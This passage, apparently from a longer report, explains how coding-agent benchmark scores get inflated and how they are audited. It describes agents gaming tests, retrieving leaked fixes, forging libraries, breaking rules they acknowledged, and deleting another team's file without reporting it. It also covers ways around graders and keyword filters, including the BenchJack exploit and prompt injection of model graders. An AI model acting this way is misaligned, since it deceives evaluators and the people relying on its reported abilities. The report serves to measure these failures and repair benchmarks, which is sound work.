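Instructions did not end the cheating. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still had at least one pass obtained by cheating. In seven cases, an agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. The number of tasks with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which the agent looked for the flag on the test system rose from 15 to 20. Adams and colleagues tried a similar instruction at Poolside and also saw less cheating, though some remained. They think defining cheating in the prompt also makes it fair for a tester to penalise an agent that does it. AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

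### How training can teach the habit

Developers often train coding agents on tasks like those in SWE-bench and reward them for passing the hidden tests. If an agent can access the fix, it can earn the reward by copying it, and training then makes copying more likely.

Poolside suspected a shortcut when a training run for its model Laguna M.1 rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, without similar gains on other benchmarks. That score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams and colleagues traced the rise to project histories that still contained the fixes.

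Removing the projects' later history did not stop the agent from looking for answers. It looked for the projects on GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, it searched web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. Blocking GitHub also caused problems for other parts of the harness, which needed the site to install software.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a more direct comparison. The team trained a coding model with and without a filter meant to stop it from retrieving the fixes. In both cases, they first removed the usual traces of later commits. Without the filter, the model learned to recover the fixes with various Git commands as it became more capable, for example by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading a fresh copy.

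The filter blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl" (a program for downloading web pages), and told the model why. The team then read some transcripts and concluded that the behaviour had effectively stopped. The average number of steps per task rose from about 50 to 130 during this training. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding copying can teach a model to copy. The filter is less reassuring because it looks for particular words, and an agent could get around it by downloading a later release from a package registry.

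A model may keep looking for fixes even when none are available. Gui tested nine models on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, with three attempts per task. He cut off the network, removed later commits and gave the agents read-only access to files. Nearly every model still tried to find the fix at least once, mostly on the harder tasks. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that the video software FFmpeg had a fix for the bug, tried to download it and failed. It then searched the project's history before working out a solution from the code.

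Gui argues that models learned this habit from training tasks with leaked answers. Poolside's and Qwen's experience makes that plausible, but his experiment doesn't show it, because he did not train any models or have access to their training data. His count may also include some innocent behaviour. An agent that lists the software on a machine could be looking for a newer copy of the project or just checking which tools it has.

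Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's tests. Its only flagged action was checking the installed packages for a task about a build failure, which he accepts as ordinary engineering. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That is hard to accept, because Cursor found that the same model had retrieved most of its successful fixes, and in the Dreadnode study it tried to cheat on more tasks than any other model when there was no rule. The prompt, the tools or the read-only environment may explain the difference, but good behaviour in one harness is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

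### When looking things up is part of the task

Some tests need the web, including benchmarks of research agents and a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to download a YouTube video. Coding agents also have good reasons to read documentation and install packages, which is why the Qwen team did not simply turn off the network.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. To show that looking up answers has made a score misleading, an auditor has to establish that the agent had access to the answer, that it used the answer, and that the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file with the answer but doesn't use it, the score is still sound.

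An answer can be unearned by this standard even if the agent never searched for it. In one task that Shao and colleagues examined, the agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. According to the task description, the best design, with 60 comparisons, was public. The agent wrote out that design and received full marks, though the transcript showed no sign that it had tried to find one of its own. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it can discover a sorting network.

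Other cases are less clear. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent had to reproduce a program that draws three-dimensional scenes. The agent found smallpt, a short public program that solves a similar problem, and borrowed ideas from it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues don't call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important part of programming. A reasonable rule is to allow material that helps with many tasks of this kind, such as documentation or a known technique, but not the solution to the task in the test.

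The right score for a buyer to use depends on what the agent will be doing. A company that wants an agent to copy known security fixes into an old version of an open-source program would want it to find the published fixes, so the score with open access may be the better guide. The score from the strict harness is more relevant for bugs in private code and new bugs in public code.

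## Checking whether an agent exploited the grading

An agent that can't find a published solution may still be able to get a wrong answer accepted. A user needs to know whether the grader has weaknesses an agent could exploit, and whether the agent exploited them in the run behind the published score. Anyone can look for weaknesses if the grader's code is public, but finding out whether the agent exploited them requires evidence from the run.

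### Where graders are weak

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews reported cases of reward hacking and sorts the underlying faults into eight classes. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied medical questions.) In most of these faults, the grader relies on something the agent can see or change.

Some benchmarks run their tests in the same environment where the agent worked. The agent may have changed the software that the tests depend on, so a pass is no longer good evidence that its code works. Administrator rights and open internet access give it more ways to interfere. Moving the grader to another machine helps, but not if the grader runs the agent's code without protection or accepts whatever result that code reports. The fix is to grade in a separate environment, give the agent only the permissions it needs, and base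 the verdict on evidence that the agent's code can't alter.

An agent can exploit the grading by reading the tests and writing code that does nothing but pass them, or by editing the tests to weaken them. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the nonprofit research group METR found in 2025 that models exploited the grading in up to 100% of runs on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. Benchmark authors can keep the tests and reference solutions inaccessible until the agent has finished, and restore the original test files before grading. SWE-Bench Pro used to rely on an instruction telling agents not to edit tests, but Dan and colleagues explain that the grader in version 2 undoes such edits.

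An agent can exploit hidden tests if it can guess what they contain, as it could with the SymPy test that reuses the input from the bug report. A grader that looks for certain keywords in a written answer has a similar weakness. Benchmark authors can test with inputs that don't appear in the task description, and can submit empty or deliberately wrong answers to see whether the grader rejects them. On all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. The empty-answer check would have exposed the fault in τ-bench's airline tasks, though it can't detect subtler faults.

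When another model does the grading, the agent's answer is part of the grader's prompt. If the harness doesn't clearly separate the answer from the rest of the prompt, the grader may follow instructions hidden in it. The fix is to mark the answer as material to judge and to test the grader on answers written to mislead it. False evidence of finished work can also mislead graders. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of CAIS says agents doing freelance jobs might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A grader that sees only the picture could easily accept it, so it needs the 3D file as well.

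### What BenchJack proves

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for these faults. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles material from the system under test. It then checks the design against the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

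The team ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop software and command-line work. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified needed only a nine-line file. The harness restores the known test files before grading but keeps other files from the agent's patch, and one such file could change the reported result of every test.

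Some of the 219 flaws can't be used to cheat on their own and only make another weakness easier to exploit. Internet access, for example, does no harm if nothing useful is online. The working exploits are much stronger evidence because anyone can run them and see the score. They prove that a system can get a near-perfect score on these benchmarks without any of the ability they are meant to test.

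BenchJack's results don't prove that any published score came from exploiting the grading. BenchJack could study the benchmark's code in advance, and its only aim was a high score. An agent in an ordinary test has a task to work on, often can't see the grader and may never try to influence it. An agent that used the SWE-bench exploit on every task would pass nearly all of them, so a score of 70% is a sign that the agent didn't use the exploit on every task, though it may have used it on some.

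BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, Wang and colleagues alternated between attacking the benchmark and fixing what the attack had found. The share of tasks open to exploitation fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, it reached zero within three rounds, although a different attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. The repairs also don't correct scores that developers published earlier. To correct those, a tester would have to regrade the saved answers or repeat the run.

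### Grading again in a clean container

Dan and colleagues repaired the harness that grades SWE-Bench Pro. The agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and programs, and the original harness then ran the hidden tests in that same container. It restored the test files but not the installed programs, so a script that fixed nothing could get full marks by replacing the program that runs the tests.

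Version 2 saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container, and runs the tests there. Only this second grade counts, and anything the agent changed outside the patch, such as an installed program or a stored software library, doesn't affect it.

The second grading caught several forged libraries. With the network closed, agents sometimes couldn't download a library their code needed, so they built a fake version or altered a stored copy. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a library. All these attempts passed in the agent's own container and failed in the clean one.

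The effect on the scores was small. Three tasks out of 642 is less than half a percentage point, so Gemini would have scored about 95.4% instead of 94.9%. A script could have earned full marks on this benchmark under the old grading, but the agents that Dan and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from this weakness. On a benchmark where agents need more missing libraries, a larger share of their passes might depend on the weakness.

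A clean container can't catch a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library saved among the project's own files. Dan and colleagues therefore search the patches for signs of forgery, such as large new folders that resemble another company's software. They also scan the transcripts for changes to stored libraries. The exploit for SWE-bench Verified would also work in a clean container, because its nine-line file is part of the submitted patch. Stopping it requires a grader that removes such files or doesn't rely on results they can alter. A clean container also doesn't help with memorised fixes or accidentally weak tests.

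A reader should also check which results received the second grading. Dan and colleagues graded the runs in their comparison of three scaffolds only once, in the container the agent had used, so an agent could have passed by forging a library.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a tester finds cheating, the score can depend heavily on how the tester counts the affected runs. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The figure does not mean that the agent can run for four hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

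METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. To get from these results to a time horizon, METR's method fits a curve of this form:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

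Suppose an agent makes two attempts at each of five task lengths, with these invented results:

| Time a person needs | One attempt | The other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | solved | solved |
| 2 hours | solved | failed |
| 4 hours | solved | cheated |
| 8 hours | solved | cheated |
| 16 hours | failed | cheated |

The agent solved five tasks honestly, failed two and cheated on three. The grader accepted all three cheated answers. A tester who has spotted the cheating can treat those runs in any of three ways:

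| Treatment of runs with cheating | Pass rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 hours |
| Drop them | 5 of 7 (71%) | about 9 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 (80%) | about 89 hours |

Counting the cheating as success raises the pass rate by 30 points, but it makes the time horizon more than twenty times as long. The cheating happened on the longer tasks, so counting it makes the success curve nearly flat, and the curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The 89-hour figure is extrapolated from tasks of at most 16 hours.

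METR (2026) got a similar spread for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its standard method counts runs with cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Dropping those runs gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models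 cheat.

Each way of handling these runs makes an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting them all as failures assumes that the model would not have solved the task, which is often wrong, as Cursor's audit showed for retrieved fixes. Dropping them assumes that the remaining runs are typical. Sol's were not, because METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes treats the ability to get past METR's grader as the ability to do the work.

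Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a buyer who needs an agent to follow rules, but a safety team that does this risks underestimating what the model could do. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, though, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. To get a better estimate of the time horizon, METR would need to repair the affected tasks and run them again.

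### How often models take the opportunity

Several groups have built tests that measure cheating directly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that returns 5 and the test expects 6, no program can both follow the instructions and pass. Every pass therefore counts as cheating, and nobody has to interpret a transcript. According to Hamin and Edelman, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

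This design makes the grading unusually clear, but it differs from a normal benchmark, where an honest agent can hope to solve the task. Here it can only fail or give up. An agent might also think that the instructions contain a mistake and that the tests show what the user really wants. The rate is a good measure of what a model does when instructions and tests conflict, but it doesn't measure the share of unearned passes on the original benchmark.

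Each task in CheatBench, a benchmark from CAIS, contains a planted shortcut that could lead the agent to a finished solution. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes ten categories of task, including mathematics, research, programming and professional work. The instructions don't forbid using the shortcut, because the test is meant to check whether the model recognises that using it would defeat the purpose of the task.

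In one case, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened the file. That is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Other cases are probably less clear, since an employee writing a report would normally read a colleague's notes if they found them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 used the planted material in 5% of some game tasks but in 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. Some of that difference may come from how obvious it was that the material was off limits.

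Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Reward hacking is one of its 17 benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

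The table compares published rates from CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker. The September figures come from Infobae, the October figures from IT Brew, and the December figures from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A dash means these articles give no overall rate.

| Model | CheatBench, September | CheatBench, October | Gray Swan, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 11% | 4.1% |
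| OpenAI Astra | 48.2% | – | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 39% | – |
| Gemini | – | 75% | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) |
| Grok | 81.5% (4.6) | 78% | 50.9% (4.7) |

Opus 5.5 has a low rate in both tests, while Gemini and Grok have high rates in both. Gray Swan (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the lowest rates on its tracker, between 0.7% and 9.5%.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It also has commercial ties to companies it ranks highly. Its website names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its security platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as an OpenAI board member. The CheatBench results make these ties a less likely explanation for the ranking, because Astra had the lowest rate on that benchmark in September and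 Opus 5.5 did in October.

### Why the rates and rankings differ

The measured rate of cheating depends on what testers count as cheating. CheatBench counts opening a planted file even if nobody has forbidden it, while Gray Swan's scenarios include harmful side effects unrelated to finding an answer. The rate also depends on the denominator. For Cybench, CAISI's 0.3% was a share of all records, while the 37.1% that Kouremetis and colleagues found was a share of passes. They also cite a study called Meerkat, which found cheating in 3.4% of successful transcripts. The three audits also covered different models and runs, so even one benchmark has no single rate of cheating.

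An agent's cheating rate also depends on its opportunity to cheat. CheatBench places an answer where the agent may find it, but on an ordinary benchmark the agent has to discover a weakness itself. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs when AISI tested it on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Prompts can also change the rate, and Mazeika told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes be effective.

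Rankings can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the models behave the same way. Suppose one model, like Fable 5.1, cheats on 5% of games and 100% of knowledge work, and another cheats on 50% of both. If a test is 80% games and 20% knowledge work, the first model's overall rate is 24% and it looks more honest than the second. If the proportions are reversed, its rate is 81% and it looks much worse.

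Two editions of the same test can also give different results. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Muse Spark 1.3 among the models in the September edition of CheatBench. Astra had the lowest rate in that edition, at 48.2%, so Muse Spark's must have been at least that high. A month later, IT Brew reported Muse Spark's rate as 39%. CAIS may have changed the tasks, the scoring or the model's settings between the two editions. The 24tv.ua article also reports that several models ran in their own developers' scaffolds, including Astra in Codex and Fable in Claude Code, so the rates reflect the scaffolds as well as the models.

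Small differences may also be due to chance. If each of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios had only one variant, five repeats would make 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single hack. The Wilson interval would run from 0.1% to 4.4%, which includes Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%. Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the real uncertainty would be greater. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

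### From a model's rate to a particular score

Gemini 3.8 Flash shows how poorly these rates transfer. It hacked in 62.8% of Gray Swan's tests, but on SWE-Bench Pro V2 the clean container exposed forged libraries on only three of 642 tasks. The second figure covers just one kind of exploit, so it isn't a full count of Gemini's attempts to cheat. Still, reducing Gemini's coding score by 62.8% would be badly wrong. A sound grader can also reject an exploit, so an attempt to cheat doesn't always raise the score.

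A low rate of cheating on another test can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model with a 4% rate on that test takes a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. If it cheats at the same rate there and every exploit works, it gains up to 20 unearned passes, or four percentage points. That is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The model might also cheat much more often on the benchmark if the grading has a weakness that is easier to find, or that resembles one it was rewarded for exploiting in training.

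The rates also include only the cheating that testers detect. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to avoid detection. Mazeika is similarly concerned that training could accidentally teach models to hide their cheating. Developers can also tune a model to a public test of cheating, as they can to any other benchmark.

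Evidence about a particular score must come from the run that produced it. If the developer has saved the agent's answers, a tester can repair the grader and grade the same answers again. Suppose an agent passed 400 of 500 tasks, and 388 of those answers still pass under the repaired grader. The other 12 passes depended on the old grader. If no earlier failure now passes, the score falls from 80% to 77.6%. Using the same answers removes the variation between runs, but the tester still has to check that the repaired grader hasn't rejected correct work.

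## Checking whether the tasks and their grading are sound

If tests require details missing from the instructions, they reject correct solutions and lower the score. Tests that check too little let wrong solutions pass, which raises the score. Overly strict tests are easier to notice because people tend to investigate when several strong models fail the same task, while a wrong solution that passes looks like any other success.

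### How good work fails and bad work passes

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. According to the bug report, pylint's diagrams should show the types that programmers have declared. The original fix happened to add a function named get\_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name, so a patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. OpenAI also describes a SymPy task whose original fix repaired three bugs. The instructions mention only one of them, but the tests check all three.

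In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dan and colleagues describe tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose tests don't check the requested feature. One task asks for a new caching layer, but its tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass. Another asks for a change to the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

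Both kinds of fault come from reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. The programmers wanted to check their own change, often after discussing it at length with colleagues, and had no reason to make the tests fair to every other solution.

### OpenAI's two audits

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the problem's description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

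The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, which are more likely than the rest to have unfair tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that a smaller share of problems is invalid, roughly 5% to 10%, and notes that looser criteria would bring it closer to 5%. The audit is also a poor way to measure how common lenient tests are, since a model is unlikely to keep failing a problem that has them.

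OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and model attempts. Those 286 then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

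The engineers' judgments matched the agent review's categories in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to report several faults in one task. The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. The engineers may still have missed many lenient tests, because they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, partly on the basis of failed attempts. Lenient tests were the most common fault in the LessWrong audit, which covered 100 tasks chosen at random. That audit relied at least partly on Claude's assessments, so it isn't a human check on OpenAI's result.

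OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because blaming the tests makes its own models' failures look less serious. But it helped create SWE-bench Verified and had publicly endorsed SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits also embarrassed it. The best reason to believe the second audit is that Scale AI, which has the opposite interest, later repaired or removed even more tasks.

### Can a score be too high for a broken benchmark?

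If the 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in OpenAI's estimate rejected every correct solution, a system that honestly solved all the others would score 70%. Yet OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, 75 more than an honest system could pass under that assumption.

This argument assumes that every broken task is impossible to pass, which is not true. Tasks with lenient tests are broken but easier to pass. Leaving them out raises the ceiling:

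| Tasks assumed impossible to pass | Number | Ceiling | Passes above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the benchmark | 219 | 70.0% | 75 |
| Agent review, without lenient tests | 170 | 76.7% | 26 |
| Engineers, without lenient tests | 180 | 75.4% | 36 |

An honest solver can also pass some of the remaining broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement, such as a function name that follows the naming pattern in nearby code. An overly strict test may accept the most obvious solution and reject only less common ones. So a score of 80.3% does not prove that anything improper happened.

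It would still take a lot of good guesses. A system that honestly solved 90% of the 561 tasks in the second row would pass 505, and would need to pass another 82 of the 170 broken ones, or 48%. Dan and colleagues give some idea of how realistic this is. They looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired, and found 18 that every system they had tested had failed before the repair. So at most a third of these tasks could be passed by guessing. The 27 tasks may be harder to guess than most, because the team noticed some of them when models failed them.

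A model can also learn a requirement missing from the instructions by looking up the published fix. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's standard harness, above every ceiling in the table, and 73.0% in the strict harness, below the two corrected ceilings. These scores fit the idea that published fixes supplied the missing details, although in the strict harness Opus also lost access to fixes for tasks that had nothing wrong with them.

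The same problem can exist when a score is below the ceiling. If all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%, above the best score of 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. One of them required a new parameter called edit\_only, which the instructions didn't explicitly specify. According to the model's reasoning, Django, the web software in question, had probably added this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had evidently learned about the change in training. Checking which broken tasks a system passed is therefore more useful than comparing its total score with a ceiling. A pass that depends on an arbitrary name is much more suspicious than one that depends on a common convention.

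### Faults that only capable agents reveal

Benchmark authors can't find every fault in advance, because some appear only when agents get far enough into a task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. Early agents often got stuck installing old software. A new agent later scored close to 100%, after some manual corrections to the grading. The team then used an AI tool to review the transcripts of the strongest agents and checked the suspicious cases by hand.

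Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 had shortcuts. Four had both, so 31 tasks (69%) were affected. The errors were of four kinds:

- Seven tasks had grading errors. In one, a result appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a chart, and the grader accepted only the rounded number.
- Four were unsolvable, for example because a dataset was no longer online.
- Three had unclear or incorrect questions.
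- One had the wrong reference answer. It asked for the highest value on a chart's vertical axis, but the answer key gave the lowest.

The shortcuts let an agent answer without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Careful testing in advance also missed a task whose answer could vary. The task gave the same answer in all three trial runs, and the team found the variation when they investigated why several competent agents had failed.

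Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the affected tasks, edited the other 15 and added ten new ones, which left 39. The best agent scored 100% on the new version and the next four scored 97.4%, a difference of one task. The 95% Wilson intervals for these scores are 91% to 100% and 87% to 99.5%, so accuracy no longer separates these agents. Other measures still do, such as cost. GPT-5.3-Codex was as accurate as GPT-5.4 at its "high" effort setting and cost about 60% less.

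### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues used strong agents in a similar way to repair SWE-Bench Pro. After two rounds of repairs, they checked all 731 tasks again. In one check, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and original fix, without running anything. In the other, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and another model judged whether a flaw in the task caused each failure. The attempts exposed 39 faulty tasks that the first check had missed. Together the two checks flagged 200 tasks, the same number as OpenAI's agent review, though the tasks may differ.

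Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the flags were justified. They required the instructions to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmer achieved it. They edited the instructions to meet this rule and left the tests as they were. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then wrote a solution using only the edited instructions. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good safeguard because someone who already knows the answer can easily overlook a gap in the instructions.

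The team repaired 391 of the 642 tasks in version 2 and removed 89 others, so the work affected 480 of the original 731.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little or the wrong details | 1 | 33 |
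| Fault in the grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the 228 repairs to the grading set-up were technical changes, such as running only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests, so it would be wrong to conclude that 66% of the original tasks were unfair. The first four rows contain 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate even though the two teams used different categories.

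Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired version. The repairs explain only part of the increase over 80.3%, because Opus 5 is newer than the models in OpenAI's audit, but they clearly helped. On the original version, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together failed 44 runs because the grader could not install its tests over a file the agent had also edited. In some of these tasks, every correct solution had to edit that file. After the repair, none of their runs failed this way.

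Clearer instructions also helped systems solve more tasks. In one task, a security scanner has to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Once the instructions said to drop ".app", all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. The leading systems all now solve 15 of the 18 repaired tasks that every system had previously failed. The repaired benchmark is fairer, but it may also be easier than ordinary programming, where nobody has checked that the request mentions everything the tests cover.

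### Wrong patches that still pass

The table of repairs shows that the engineers removed tasks whose tests they found too lenient instead of writing new tests. They repaired only one such task, by adding a check. A weakness of this method is that any lenient test they didn't notice is still in version 2.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the task. The model had one attempt with the same information as an ordinary agent and one with the tests visible. Rajan counted a success only if the wrong patch failed an additional test that the original fix passed. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from version 2. In one case, the task was to rewrite search queries, and the patch simply contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

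The 95% Wilson interval for 23 out of 100 is 16% to 32%, or about 100 to 210 of the 642 tasks. The true number could be higher, because on another 35 sampled tasks a patch passed but Rajan's checks did not show whether it was correct, and a more persistent attacker might find further weaknesses. It could also be lower, because models made the final judgments about which patches were wrong and no person reviewed them.

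Rajan's earlier work on SWE-bench Verified shows how much such a rate depends on the attacker and the definition of "wrong". It covered 49 problems from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the attacker saw the tests and part of the original fix.

| Attacker | Behaves differently from the original fix | Differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
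| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch can differ from the original fix on some unmentioned input and still be a good solution. An earlier version of the paper gave the first figure as 28.6%, but Rajan lowered it after finding that the patches counted as wrong on three problems were the original fix.

Like BenchJack's exploits, these patches show only what the tests allow. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined patches from ordinary runs. For each passing patch, an AI agent wrote new tests and kept only those that the original fix also passed. A second agent checked that each test followed from the instructions. The new tests rejected 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on SWE-bench Verified, lowering its score from 80.5% to 74.4%, and 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, lowering its score from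 51.4% to 36.4%. Both corrected scores still count correct patches as failures if overly strict tests rejected them.

Estimates of how much to correct scores also differ. On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches, but Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. The models and runs were different, but the main reason for the gap seems to be how strictly each team judged differences between a patch and the original fix. In Rajan's tests, 542 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the original fix on something the instructions mentioned, and 12 of these remained after three rounds of review by models. Rajan calls that a lower bound, and the rate from Yao and colleagues may well be too high.

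Human reviewers are stricter than the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), current maintainers of the projects reviewed patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The review covered 95 tasks and five models, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the patches. They may have had reasons that tests aren't meant to cover, such as untidy code, so whether they would merge a patch is a separate standard from whether it fixes the bug.

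### Comparing versions and nearly perfect scores

Repairing a benchmark can greatly change the same model's score. Suppose a model passes 585 of 731 tasks (80%), and the repair removes 89 tasks, 45 of which the model had passed. That leaves 540 passes out of 642. If fixes to the remaining tasks turn 70 of the model's failures into passes, its score becomes 610 out of 642, or 95%. The 15-point rise is not evidence of progress, because the model has not changed.

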